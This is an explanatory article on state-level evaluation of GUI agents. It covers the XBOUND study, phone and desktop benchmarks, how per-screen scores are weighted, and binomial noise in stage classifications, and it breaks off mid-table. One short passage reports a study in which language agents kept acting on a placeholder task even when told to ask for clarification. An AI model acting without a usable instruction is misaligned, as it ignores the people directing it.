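# State-Level Evaluation of GUI Agents: Testing What an Agent Can Do from a Fixed Screen

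## Screens, instructions, actions and whole tasks

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out instructions by operating the graphical user interface of a phone or computer. It does this roughly as a person does, by looking at the screen and then tapping, typing or scrolling. Developers usually judge these agents by how many whole tasks they finish. State-level evaluation is a narrower test. The tester holds one screen fixed, gives the agent many different instructions on it, and scores only the next action for each. The results show in some detail what an agent can do from a given screen. It is less clear how well they predict success on real tasks, because a real task involves many screens and an early mistake can change every screen after it.

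### How a GUI agent works

The agent runs in a loop. It receives an instruction and the current screen, usually as a screenshot, and returns one action. Software performs that action on the device, and the agent receives the new screen with the same instruction. The loop ends when the agent signals that it has finished or runs out of steps. *XBOUND* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study built around single screens, represents one turn of the loop as *A*ₜ = *G*(*S*ₜ, *I*), where the agent *G* produces the action *A*ₜ from the instruction *I* and the screen state *S*ₜ, which is whatever the display shows at step *t*.

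Most working agents also receive a history of earlier screens, actions or reasoning, because a screenshot does not show what happened two steps ago. The agent in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) receives the current screen and a list of the actions so far. It gets the screen as an accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on the screen with their labels, positions and settings, which Android maintains for assistive software. It receives no images.

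Li and colleagues recorded eight types of action: click, long press, enter text, scroll, go to the home screen, go back, open an app, and wait. For their agent they added a ninth, terminate, for when the task looks complete or impossible. Several actions need details, such as a target for a click, the text to enter, or a direction for a scroll. Finding the right place on the screen from a description such as "the search icon" is a separate skill called grounding.

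Instructions can be high-level, stating a goal that takes several steps, or low-level, commanding a single step. Li and colleagues collected both kinds from the same people. Each annotator wrote down a goal, such as "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am", and then carried it out on a physical phone. Before each action, the annotator typed a short description of it as if telling someone else what to do, such as "add a new alarm" or "set the hours to 6".

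Agents score higher when they get low-level instructions, because they no longer have to plan each step themselves. GPT-4 Turbo, with a prompt designed for phone control but no extra training, chose the right action on 42.1% of steps when it had only the goal, and on 55.0% when it also had the command for that step. Adding the step command raised the score of the best model that Li and colleagues trained on their own demonstrations from 71.5% to 86.6%. A score for single actions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of instruction the agent received.

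### One screen, three tests

For example, the player screen of a music app shows a paused song and five controls: a search icon, a play button, a heart that saves the song to the user's favourites, a shuffle switch (off) and a volume slider (at 40%).

Suppose a dataset contains a recording of someone using this app with the instruction "Play 'Blue Train'", and on this screen the person tapped the search icon. That tap is the reference action. The tester shows an agent the same screen and instruction and checks whether its next action matches that tap. Step accuracy is the share of steps, across all recordings, on which the agent's action is correct. The agent's mistakes don't carry over to later steps, because each step starts from the screen the demonstrator reached, whatever the agent did before.

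The tester could instead run the app and let the agent tap search, type the title, pick a result and carry on until it stops. A script then checks the device to see whether "Blue Train" is playing. The task success rate is the share of tasks that pass such a check. Any route to the song counts, so an agent passes even if it taps the heart by accident and undoes it first, or reaches the song through the favourites list. An agent that handles the first three screens perfectly and then picks a cover version fails, and the result does not show how far it got.

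State-level evaluation keeps the player screen frozen and changes the instruction. "Resume the song" requires the play button, "save this to my favourites" the heart, "turn on shuffle" the switch, "make it louder" the slider, and "find 'Blue Train'" the search icon. The agent's actions have no effect, so the song is still paused and the volume is still 40% for every instruction. The agent's per-state score for the screen is the share of instructions it answers with a correct action. This score shows a developer how much of the screen's functionality the agent can use.

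Testing only the recorded step can miss a crude failure that testing on the frozen screen reveals. An agent that taps search on every player screen, whatever the user wants, gets the recorded step right but only one of the five instructions. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for looking at single screens. If the recordings always leave a screen through the same action, an agent may have learned only that action and still have good step accuracy. Testing on the frozen screen can also miss failures. An agent that gets all five instructions right may still be unable to type the title or choose among the search results, since those steps happen on other screens.

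### Recorded screens and live devices

Offline evaluation tests an agent on recorded screens, where its actions have no effect, while online evaluation uses a live device or a simulator that responds to them. Step accuracy is an offline measure, and task success rate, as defined here, is an online one. State-level tests are usually offline too, and many of their screens come from recordings made to measure step accuracy.

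AndroidControl, a dataset that Li and colleagues released, is the main source of such recordings for phones. It holds 15,283 demonstrations across 833 Android apps, which 20 trained annotators produced over a year. The annotators chose the apps themselves, so the collection runs from Gmail and Amazon to little-known regional apps. A task takes 5.5 steps on average. The accessibility tree of a typical screen lists about 200 elements, many of which are not controls, and each recorded step uses at most one or two. This leaves much of every screen untested, and Zhang and colleagues built their many-instruction test on the screens of AndroidControl's test set.

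Papers that use AndroidControl sometimes report a "success rate", which can mislead readers used to live tests. The agent's actions aren't executed, so success here can only mean agreement with the recordings. *SE-GA* (2026), for example, reports a success rate for the dataset alongside grounding accuracy and action type accuracy (such as whether the agent chose a click when it should have).

Agreement with recordings is an imperfect standard, as the people who make the recordings admit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that offline evaluation gives no credit for taking a different route to the goal or for recovering from a mistake. Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, add that real environments do not always respond the same way twice, and they call online evaluation the "gold standard". The two teams overlap heavily, so this is largely one group's view of both methods.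 *AndroidWorld* also describes recorded datasets as proxies that correlate with real-world performance. It is harder to establish how strong that correlation is, and for which kinds of offline score.

AndroidWorld is a live test with 116 tasks in 20 apps, running on an emulated Pixel 6 phone. Each task is a template that a program fills with random details, so the number and message in "send a text message to this number with this message" change on every run. A script then checks the state of the device; for the text message, it looks in the phone's message database. Rawles and colleagues fix the app versions and set the clock to 15 October 2023, 15:34 UTC, so that every attempt starts from the same place. Their best agent completed 30.6% of the tasks in 2024, compared with 80.0% for humans.

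XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* is the best-known live test for desktop computers, with 369 tasks in web and desktop applications. Each task has a prepared starting state and its own checking script. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model at first completed 12.24%. Live tests need upkeep, and in July 2025 XLANG Lab released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, after about ten people had spent roughly two months working through more than 300 pieces of feedback. Nearly all recent scores are for that version, so they can be compared only roughly with the human figure, which comes from the original.

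### Where agents stand on live tests

Scores on OSWorld have passed that human figure. The table shows a selection from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of 7 August 2026.

| System | Date of result | Step limit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | July 2026 | 100 | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 100 | 86.0% |
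| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 100 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 15 | 42.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | July 2025 | 100 | 27.4% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | July 2025 | 100 | 27.1% |

In the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses 20 points when its limit drops from 100 steps to 15, so a task success rate depends on the step limit as well as the model. The leading system can write code as well as click, whereas Claude Fable 5 got its 86.0% through the interface alone, which makes its score more relevant for judging GUI skill. Top scores have changed little in newer compilations. Steel, a site that collects published benchmark scores, listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1% in late October 2026.

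AndroidWorld scores are harder to compare, because developers mostly run the test themselves, each with their own software around the model. LLM Reference, another site that compiles scores, listed 85.1% for H Company's Holo4-27B in September 2026, and a few developers have posted results above 90% for more elaborate systems. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, re-ran three screen-based agents with the same set-up and got 69.3% for the best, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B. They could not check a posted 77.6% for another agent, UI-Venus-1.5, because its developers had not released their evaluation pipeline.

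In the same study, Claude Code, a coding agent, completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld's tasks with text commands alone and no screenshots. The scripts check the final state of the device, which a text command can often produce as well as a tap can. Task success therefore does not necessarily measure GUI skill.

Desktop work is not a solved problem either, despite high scores on OSWorld. OSWorld's tasks are short, taking a person a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes XLANG Lab's successor benchmark, which has 108 tasks with a median of about 1.6 hours. Scripts check each result against an average of 27 checkpoints, with AI judges deciding a small part of the score. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the original tests, earned a partial score of 54.8% for checkpoints passed but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

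Later models have raised both numbers. A copy of Steel's list dated 27 November 2026 shows Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and 41.7% of tasks complete, in a run where Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 completes 32.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, but Steel identifies that score as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Task length alone may not explain the gap between these results and those on the older test. Claude Opus 5 still scores 75.7% on *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), whose tasks average 9.2 subgoals that the agent has to complete in order, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

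The reasons for failure have changed along with the scores. In 2024, XLANG Lab found that the best models struggled mainly with grounding and with knowing how to operate the software. By 2026, according to *OSWorld 2.0*, leading agents "execute local actions well" but drop a constraint that the user stated, miss a message that arrives partway through the task, guess when they should ask, or skip the final check. A test that scores the next action on one frozen screen is much better suited to catching the earlier failures than the later ones.

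This affects how to read the state-level studies, because most of them tested models from the earlier period. Zhang and colleagues tested two families of openly available models, OS-Atlas, which dates from 2024, and the early UI-TARS models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. One of these, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, scores 27.4% in the table above, less than a third of Claude Fable 5's score. Age explains more of that gap than openness does, since Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, scores 82.0% in Steel's list. Scores for OS-Atlas and early UI-TARS are useful for understanding how state-level evaluation works and what sort of error it picks up, but they are a poor guide to the limits of agents in late 2026.

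## Scoring one screen against many instructions

A recorded trajectory tests only one action on each screen, such as tapping the search icon on the music player. Zhang and colleagues built XBOUND to test the others. It tests whether an agent can pick the right action for each of several tasks on the same screen, and whether it can recognise that one action serves several tasks.

They also object that ordinary scores hide repeated failures on similar screens. An agent might fail on the player screen in one task and on a nearly identical player screen in another. Step accuracy counts these as two wrong steps among thousands, so a developer can't see that both happened in the same place. Zhang and colleagues compare a screen's exits to blood vessels, where a single rupture can do severe damage. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, since apps often offer two routes to the same result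 and people use some controls far more than others. But a developer would still want to know if an agent can't use the volume slider.

The detailed scores, which cover five agents, are in the May 2025 version of the study. Zhang and colleagues revised it in September 2025, changing the range of agents and renaming parts of the method. The revised abstract ranks UI-TARS as the strongest model with 7 billion parameters, reports that smaller models have a limited understanding of single screens, and identifies planning by GPT models as a bottleneck, but it gives no numbers for these findings.

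### Writing instructions for a recorded screen

The ideal data for such a test is what the May version calls a trajectory tree. Each instruction has its own trajectory, and trajectories that pass through the same screen form a tree that branches there. From a page of flight results, for example, one branch might lead to a booking and another to a list sorted by price.

Recording a full tree would mean carrying out every branch to its end. Zhang and colleagues took a cheaper route. They started from AndroidControl's test recordings and used language models to write the extra instructions, following OS-Genesis, a 2024 method that works backwards from what an interface offers to tasks a person might want done. The process has three steps:

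1. Software finds the visible, clickable elements on a screenshot from its accessibility tree and draws a numbered red box around each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then picks five elements to interact with. For each one it writes a command for a single step, an analysis of what could follow, and a high-level goal that the step would serve.
2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba that reads images and text, receives the command and the number of the control. It turns them into a reference action, such as a click or a long press.
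3. GPT-4o-mini looks at the screenshot again, now with a red dot where the action would land, and answers yes or no to whether the step brings the goal closer. Instructions that get a "no" drop out.

Zhang and colleagues call the result a "pseudo" trajectory tree because each new branch is one action long. They acknowledge that some reference actions may be wrong, since nobody carried out the new goals on a device.

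The finished set has 43,759 instructions across 1,536 recordings. Li and colleagues report that AndroidControl recordings average 5.5 steps, so the set covers an estimated 8,400 screens with about five instructions each, though the number of instructions varies by screen.

This main set is the "width" dimension of XBOUND, in which different instructions mostly require different controls. A smaller "depth" set of 13,460 instructions reuses goals that GPT-4o-mini wrote for the next screen and pairs each with the recorded action that leads to that screen, so several goals share one correct action. If the depth set covers most of the recorded steps, it averages fewer than two instructions per screen, which strongly affects how to interpret its scores.

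### Two ways to average

Suppose the test has *s* screens. Screen *x* has *m*ₓ instructions, and the agent answers *c*ₓ of them correctly. The two measures in the May version are then:

Step accuracy = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₛ) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₛ)

Explore Metric = (*c*₁/*m*₁ + *c*₂/*m*₂ + … + *c*ₛ/*m*ₛ) / *s*

Step accuracy pools all the instructions and weights them equally, while the Explore Metric computes a per-state score for each screen and weights the screens equally. Both use the same judgements of which actions are correct, so they differ only in weighting.

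The weighting can change the score a lot. Say an agent answers all five instructions correctly on screen A and fails the only instruction on screen B. Pooling all six instructions gives a score of 83%, while averaging the two per-state scores, 100% and 0%, gives 50%.

A short derivation shows when this happens. Write *a*ₓ for the per-state score *c*ₓ/*m*ₓ, and use a bar for an average over screens. The number of correct answers on a screen is *m*ₓ*a*ₓ, so step accuracy equals the average of *m*ₓ*a*ₓ divided by the average count *m̄*. The covariance of count and score, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is the average of *m*ₓ*a*ₓ minus *m̄* × *ā*. The Explore Metric is *ā*. Subtracting it from step accuracy therefore leaves:

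Step accuracy − Explore Metric = cov(*m*, *a*) / *m̄*

In the example, the average count is 3 and the covariance is 1, so the gap is one third, or 33 points. The gap is zero if every screen has the same number of instructions, however badly the agent does on some screens. It is also zero if screens with many instructions are neither easier nor harder than the rest. Step accuracy is the higher of the two scores when the agent does better on screens with more instructions.

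The XBOUND prompt specifies five controls per screen, so the counts probably don't vary enough to create a large gap. If the counts had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the per-state scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the gap couldn't exceed 6 points. A correlation of 0.25 between count and score would make it 1.5 points.

### The two averages for five agents

The May version's results look much like that. All five agents ran without any history of earlier steps.

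| Agent | Width: step accuracy | Width: Explore Metric | Depth: step accuracy | Depth: Explore Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-4B-Pro | 42.82% | 41.92% | 30.24% | 31.80% |
| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro | 59.50% | 57.59% | 53.22% | 53.44% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 68.20% | 66.96% | 52.40% | 50.53% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 67.57% | 66.08% | 53.41% | 52.02% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 65.82% | 64.25% | 79.69% | 76.44% |

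The largest gap between step accuracy and the Explore Metric is 3.25 points, for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the depth set. The Explore Metric is lower in eight of the ten comparisons and higher for both OS-Atlas models on the depth set. Both measures rank the agents in the same order on the width set. On the depth set, OS-Atlas-7B-Pro and UI-TARS-7B-DPO swap places, with the UI-TARS model ahead by 0.19 points in step accuracy and behind by 1.42 on the Explore Metric. Zhang and colleagues' claim that OS-Atlas-7B-Pro outperforms both older UI-TARS models on the depth set therefore holds only for the Explore Metric.

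The gap between step accuracy and the Explore Metric is wider for some types of app. On email screens in the width set, OS-Atlas-7B-Pro scores 50.58% on step accuracy and 46.18% on the Explore Metric. On shopping screens in the depth set, UI-TARS-7B-SFT scores 48.47% and 42.98%. Within its group, each agent does worse on the screens with fewer instructions.

The two measures have to agree closely whenever screens have similar numbers of instructions, even if someone marked answers right or wrong at random. Zhang and colleagues take this agreement as a sign of the Explore Metric's "scientific validity", but evidence of validity would have to come from outside, for example from a comparison with success on a live device. They also argue that the metric's slightly lower values make it "a more precise measurement of the actual performance" of the agents. A score is not more precise because it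 is lower, and the gap between the measures depends only on how instruction counts happen to correlate with difficulty.

Either average can be the more statistically precise one, meaning the one that would change less if the tester drew new screens and new instructions. Pooling all the instructions would be more precise if an agent were equally good on every screen, because the Explore Metric gives a screen with one instruction as much weight as a screen with ten. But if instructions on the same screen nearly always succeeded or failed together, extra instructions would add little information, and weighting screens equally would be more precise.

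Step accuracy estimates the chance of a correct action on an instruction drawn at random from the test set. The Explore Metric estimates the same chance when a screen is drawn at random first, then one of its instructions. Neither matches what users experience, because a user opens some screens hundreds of times and others never. A developer with usage data could weight the screens by how often users open them.

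Either way, the error bar has to account for which instructions share a screen. Miller discusses the same problem in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. Treating those questions as independent gives the wrong standard error. Clustered standard errors correct for this by allowing results within a group to be correlated. If a model always gets either all or none of a group's questions right, each group counts as a single observation.

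The design effect, a rule of thumb from survey sampling, indicates how much this matters. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives it as 1 + ρ(*n̄* − 1), where *n̄* is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. With five instructions per screen and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 43,759 instructions carry about as much information as 20,000 independent ones. The standard error for a score near 66% rises from 0.23 to 0.34 points. It may rise further because screens from the same recording or app also resemble each other, so a cautious tester would group by app. The in-domain part of AndroidControl's test set alone covers 296 apps, more than the usual minimum of about 50 groups given in *GYROval*.

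So XBOUND's overall averages are fairly precise. Comparisons between agents can be even more precise, because all five answer the same instructions and the shared difficulty of a screen cancels out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model for comparing more than two systems this way, with a separate term for each group of questions. If the model were adapted to XBOUND, it would have a separate term for each screen.

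### Sorting screens into stages

If step accuracy and the Explore Metric nearly coincide, the value of scoring by screen must come from the spread of per-state scores. An agent could average 70% by getting about 70% of instructions right on every screen, or by getting everything right on seven screens in ten and nothing on the other three. A developer would respond to these very differently, because the first agent has a general weakness and the second has a specific set of screens that need work. Both agents score 70% on the Explore Metric, and also on step accuracy if every screen has the same number of instructions, so neither average distinguishes them.

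Zhang and colleagues divide the screens into four stages by per-state score: "learning" (below 30%), "improvement" (30% to below 60%), "proficient" (60% to below 90%) and "expert" (90% and above). They base the boundaries on the shape of the score distribution. Despite their names, the stages describe a fixed model's performance on each screen rather than its improvement over time, so the same agent can be "expert" on one screen and "learning" on the next.

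On the width set, the May version reports that for the UI-TARS models, at least 20% of screens fall in the expert stage and at least 40% in the proficient stage. For OS-Atlas-4B-Pro, 37.3% of screens fall in the learning stage, as do 39.6% of email screens for OS-Atlas-7B-Pro. On the depth set, screens cluster in the learning and expert stages. The September abstract reports a similar two-peaked pattern for "instruction unification", which is apparently the new name for this dimension. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents have not understood the screens in the learning stage.

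### What chance alone would produce

Five instructions are very few to judge one screen by, and they allow only six scores: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. A single extra correct answer can change a screen's category. A third correct answer moves it from improvement to proficient, and a fifth makes it expert.

Suppose an agent's true score, the share of all reasonable instructions it would get right, is 70% on every screen. With five instructions drawn independently for each screen, it would get all five right on about 17% of screens (0.7⁵), three or four on 67%, two on 13%, and one or none on 3%. These differences come only from which instructions were drawn, but the stages would show them as strengths and weaknesses.

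The mixture also depends on the number of instructions. The same binomial calculation gives these shares for the same imaginary agent:

| Instructions per screen | Learning | Improvement | Proficient | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 19% | 44% | 34% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% | 67% | 17% |
| 10 | under 1% | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| 20 | under 1% | 11% | 85% | 4% |

A tester who cut the instructions from five per screen to three would double the share of expert screens without touching the agent.

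This affects how to interpret the reported shares. OS-Atlas-4B-Pro has an Explore Metric of about 42% on the width set. If its true score were 42% on every screen, 30% of its screens would fall in the learning stage with five instructions each, and 44% with four. The reported share, 37.3%, is between the two. The UI-TARS models average around 66%, so chance alone would make about 13% of their screens expert with five instructions and 19% with four. The reported share is "at least 20%".

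Screens surely differ in difficulty, and some of these stage shares must reflect that, but they can't show how much without a breakdown by number of instructions. A screen in the learning stage may be one the agent can't handle, or one where it was unlucky despite having its usual error rate.

The two-peaked pattern on the depth set is harder to explain by chance. If answers were independent and had the same success rate on every screen, the screens' scores would cluster around one value, so two peaks would suggest that screens fall into different groups. But a screen with a single instruction can only score 0% or 100%, and the depth set may have many of those. Dropping every screen with fewer than four or five instructions would show whether the peaks remain.

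A claim that the agent has or hasn't understood a screen also covers instructions nobody wrote, and GPT-4o-mini could easily have picked five different controls. This makes sampling noise a concern even if the same agent with the same settings gives the same answers every time, unless the only question is how it did on these particular instructions. Running the same five again would not help much, because repeats measure how consistent the agent is. *GYROval* cites Miller's warning against counting repeated answers to one question as independent evidence.

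### Making per-state scores more reliable

An interval around each score would at least show how little five answers can establish. The standard formula is unsuitable because it gives a perfect five a margin of error of zero, which would mean the agent is certain never to fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval, one of the alternatives it compares, runs from 48% to 100% for five out of five. For three out of five, it runs from 15% to 95%, which overlaps all four stages.

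More instructions would narrow these intervals, but only slowly. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's true score on a screen is at least 90%, a tester would need 29 correct answers out of 29. Estimating a true score near 70% to within 10 points either way takes about 80 instructions. The music player has only five controls, so 80 instructions for it would mostly be rewordings of one another. Grouping similar screens, such as all music players or all alarm pages, is a more practical way to get that many instructions. It would also address Zhang and colleagues' complaint that ordinary scoring never groups similar screens.

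For describing how uneven an agent is overall, the standard deviation of its true scores across screens is more informative than four stage shares, and estimating it doesn't require classifying individual screens. If every screen has *m* instructions and the average score is *μ*, the observed variance of the per-state scores should equal *v*(1 − 1/*m*) + *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*m*, where *v* is the variance of the true scores. With *m* = 5 and *μ* = 70%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 20 points. If the observed standard deviation were 30 points, solving for *v* would give a true standard deviation of about 24 points.

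*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* describes a fuller version of this idea. Each group of questions has its own true score, scattered around the model's overall score, and a concentration parameter sets how tightly these scores cluster. A Bayesian analysis estimates all of them together, which pulls extreme scores from small groups towards the average. Suppose the overall score is 66% and the concentration parameter gives it the weight of five extra answers per screen. A screen with no correct answers out of five then gets an estimate of 33% rather than 0%, and a perfect screen gets 83% rather than 100%. Both estimates are still clearly different from the average, but they look less certain than the raw scores.

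A stricter and simpler measure is the share of screens on which the agent gets every instruction right. *Android in the Wild* (2023), an earlier dataset of phone recordings, has a similar measure for whole recordings. Its partial score gives credit for each correct step, while its complete score counts only recordings in which every step is correct. An all-correct score is easy to understand and has no arbitrary boundaries, but it is very sensitive to the number of instructions. An agent with an independent 70% chance of getting each instruction right would pass 34% of screens with three instructions and 17% with five. A fair comparison would use the same number of instructions on every screen and report the share expected by chance next to the result.

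Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could build new training examples around the email screens in the learning stage. Before spending money on that, a developer could write five new instructions for each of those screens and test the agent again. If the agent's true score were 42% on every screen, only about 30% of them would fall in the learning stage a second time. If most did, the developer would have found screens that the agent really can't use.

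## Different instructions, different controls or the same control

An agent that fails again when given new instructions may be unable to tell the controls apart, or it may not see what a goal requires next. XBOUND tests the first ability with its width set and the second with its depth set. In the September 2025 revision, Zhang and colleagues rename width "Multi-Widget Action Matching" and depth "Uni-Widget Instruction Unification", where a widget is a control.

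On the music player, a width test uses instructions such as "resume the song", "turn on shuffle" and "make it louder", which require the play button, the switch and the slider. A depth test might use "find 'Blue Train'", "play some Nina Simone" and "put on a podcast about sleep". All three of these goals start with a tap on the search icon, though only the first mentions finding anything.

Borrowing depth goals from the next screen works well when the recorded action opens a new page, but can go wrong when the action changes only one control. If the demonstrator pressed play, the next screen is the same player with the song running, and GPT-4o-mini might write the goal "turn on shuffle" from it. The reference action would then be pressing play, although the agent should go straight to the shuffle switch. GPT-4o-mini also checks whether the recorded step helps with the goal, which should remove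 most such cases, but a small model checking its own goals will probably miss some.

### Scores for width and depth

Agents with similar width scores can have very different depth scores. On the Explore Metric, UI-TARS-1.5-7B is slightly behind the earlier UI-TARS-7B-SFT on width (64.25% against 66.96%) but far ahead on depth (76.44% against 50.53%). The width and depth sets have different rules for how close a tap must land, so UI-TARS-1.5-7B's 26-point lead on depth is more informative than the 12-point difference between its own width and depth scores. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the only one of the five agents in the May version that scores higher on depth than on width.

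Zhang and colleagues credit UI-TARS-1.5-7B with a better understanding of actions. They suggest that OS-Atlas-7B-Pro's training data is less varied than that of the older UI-TARS models but closely resembles the test set, which helps the agent on depth and hurts it on width. Training data that resembles the test set could equally be helping UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The depth set's reference actions are the ones AndroidControl's annotators took, whereas language models picked the controls for the width set. An agent trained on many similar recordings may know what people usually do next on a screen, and that knowledge helps much more on depth than on width.

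The results by type of app fit this explanation fairly well. Zhang and colleagues compare five categories: art and crafts, email, news, shopping and "other". Email and shopping differ most, as the Explore Metric shows:

| Agent | Email: width | Email: depth | Shopping: width | Shopping: depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-4B-Pro | 32.69% | 29.54% | 41.91% | 30.18% |
| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro | 46.18% | 63.73% | 58.30% | 46.43% |
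| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 60.59% | 53.47% | 70.58% | 42.98% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 60.28% | 60.67% | 68.98% | 41.75% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 57.78% | 75.77% | 67.73% | 69.85% |

Email is the worst category on width for all five agents. It is the best on depth for only three, according to Zhang and colleagues' scores, although they write that it is the best for all five. On depth, it comes fourth for OS-Atlas-4B-Pro, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B does marginally better on "other". Shopping is the best category on width for all three UI-TARS models and the worst on depth for every agent except OS-Atlas-4B-Pro.

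Zhang and colleagues attribute the email pattern to a lack of diversity in email tasks. For example, if most demonstrators who reached an inbox then opened a message or wrote a new one, an agent could learn those two actions and never learn what the archive and filter buttons do. It would then do well on goals that start with one of those actions and badly on instructions that require other controls on the screen.

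### An agent that ignores the instruction

In the extreme case, an agent ignores the instruction and always taps the same control on a given screen, like the one that always taps search on the music player. With five instructions for five different controls, it scores at most 20% on width. On depth, all the goals for a screen share one reference action, so it scores either 100% or 0% on each screen, and its average is the share of screens where the control it taps matches the recorded action. If it had learned the usual next action on 60% of screens, it would score 60% on depth, more than four of the five agents in the table.

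Zhang and colleagues conclude from the two peaks in the depth scores that agents either thoroughly understand how an action relates to the goals or don't understand it at all. But the agent that ignores instructions has perfectly separated peaks, even though it understands the goals no better on the screens where it scores 100% than on those where it scores 0%.

The width scores show that real agents are not this bad. Assume five different controls per screen, and suppose an agent taps its favourite control on a share *q* of the width items and answers the rest correctly. Its score is then at most 0.2*q* + (1 − *q*). UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 64.25%, which puts *q* at no more than 45%, since any mistakes on the other items would make it lower. So the agent must use the instruction on more than half of the items. Habit could still account for a good part of its depth score.

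Models sometimes act without a usable instruction. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes tests of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, in three interactive environments. The researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx". The models sometimes kept acting, even when the prompt told them to ask for clarification, and did so more often when the situation suggested an obvious next step. This shows that a model's surroundings can be enough to prompt an action, though it doesn't prove that the model ignores the task when it has one.

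### When errors share a target

An agent that reads every instruction carefully can also have two-peaked depth scores. If it understands all three search goals on the music player but doesn't recognise the magnifying glass as a search icon, it fails all three. On width, the same gap makes it fail one instruction in five.

An agent that never misunderstands a goal but can operate only 70% of controls, scattered at random across screens, would average 70% on both width and depth. Its skill is the same on both sets, but its scores on individual screens would differ. On width, with five instructions per screen, it would get a perfect score on 17% of screens and zero on 0.2%, while on depth it would get a perfect score on 70% and zero on 30%. Similarly, if an annotator took an odd route when recording the reference action, every depth goal for that screen counts against an agent that would have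 taken the normal one.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *BiGrounder*, a grounding test with 564 elements from desktop screenshots, each paired with an instruction. They had GPT-4o reword each instruction three times and checked by hand that the new versions were unambiguous and meant the same thing. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, found 65.3% of the elements with the original wording. It found 56.0% with all four wordings and missed 26.6% with all four. For the remaining 17.4%, its success depended on the wording.

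If the four attempts at an element were independent, each with a 65.3% chance of success, the model would get all four right on about 18% of elements and all four wrong on about 1%. The actual results are heavily concentrated in these two groups. A habit of clicking the same spot on each desktop screenshot, whatever the instruction, probably isn't the main reason, because a model that did this would hardly hit two thirds of the targets. Most elements are apparently either easy or hard for the model, however the user describes them.

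### How much rewording changes the score

The 17.4% is still substantial. For about one element in six, a tester who used a single wording would record a success or failure that another wording could reverse. Each extra wording is also another chance to find an exception, so the share depends on how many wordings are used, and studies that use different numbers aren't directly comparable.

Shi and colleagues tried to reduce this sensitivity by training the model to write four instructions for an element, given its location, and then to find the element from each one. The model gets a reward for an instruction only if the wording stays close in meaning to the original and at least one of four attempts lands on the target. The resulting model, BiGrounder-4B, found 69.5% of elements with the original wording, and the share that depended on wording fell by 2.6 points to 14.8%. That drop is about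 15 of the 564 elements, so the evidence for better robustness is weaker than the evidence for better accuracy.

Scores change much more when the new instruction describes the target differently. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three related 7-billion-parameter models on 390 steps from recorded web tasks. Each step had one instruction that named the target, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and another that gave its position, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'". The correct element was the same for both. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 65.8% for GTA1-7B, from 86.9% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 91.0% to 35.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

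These drops of 27 to 56 points reflect more than sensitivity to wording, because "above 'Email'" requires the model to work out a spatial relation that the plain version doesn't involve. When UI-TARS-1.5-7B reasoned in writing first, its drop shrank from 63.3 points to 48.7. But the results also suggest that much of the models' apparent skill at finding controls is skill at matching words. Wang and colleagues describe models clicking the label "First Name" instead of the text field below it.

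GPT-4o-mini wrote the instructions in XBOUND's width set from a prompt that required details such as filenames and times as they appear on the screen, so some goals probably share words with the control they require. If a switch is labeled "Shuffle", the instruction "Turn on shuffle" is easy because it repeats the label, and "Play these in a random order" would better test whether the agent knows what the switch does.

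Real users often phrase things even less directly. In *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents for older users, agents had lower success rates on elliptical and indirect requests, such as "I can't see it, make it bigger". The study measured success on whole tasks and compared different requests instead of rewordings of the same one, so the indirect requests may have been for harder tasks.

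### Crossing controls with wordings

To separate habit, unfamiliar controls and trouble with wording, a tester needs to vary both the control and the wording on the same screen. Four wordings for each of the music player's five controls would make 20 instructions. The table shows what some imaginary agents would do with them.

| Agent | Correct out of 20 | Where the errors fall |
|---|---|---|
| Always taps search | 4 | Every instruction for another control, always with a tap on search |
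| Doesn't recognise the heart | 16 | All four instructions for the heart |
| Can't follow one indirect wording per control | 15 | One instruction for each control |
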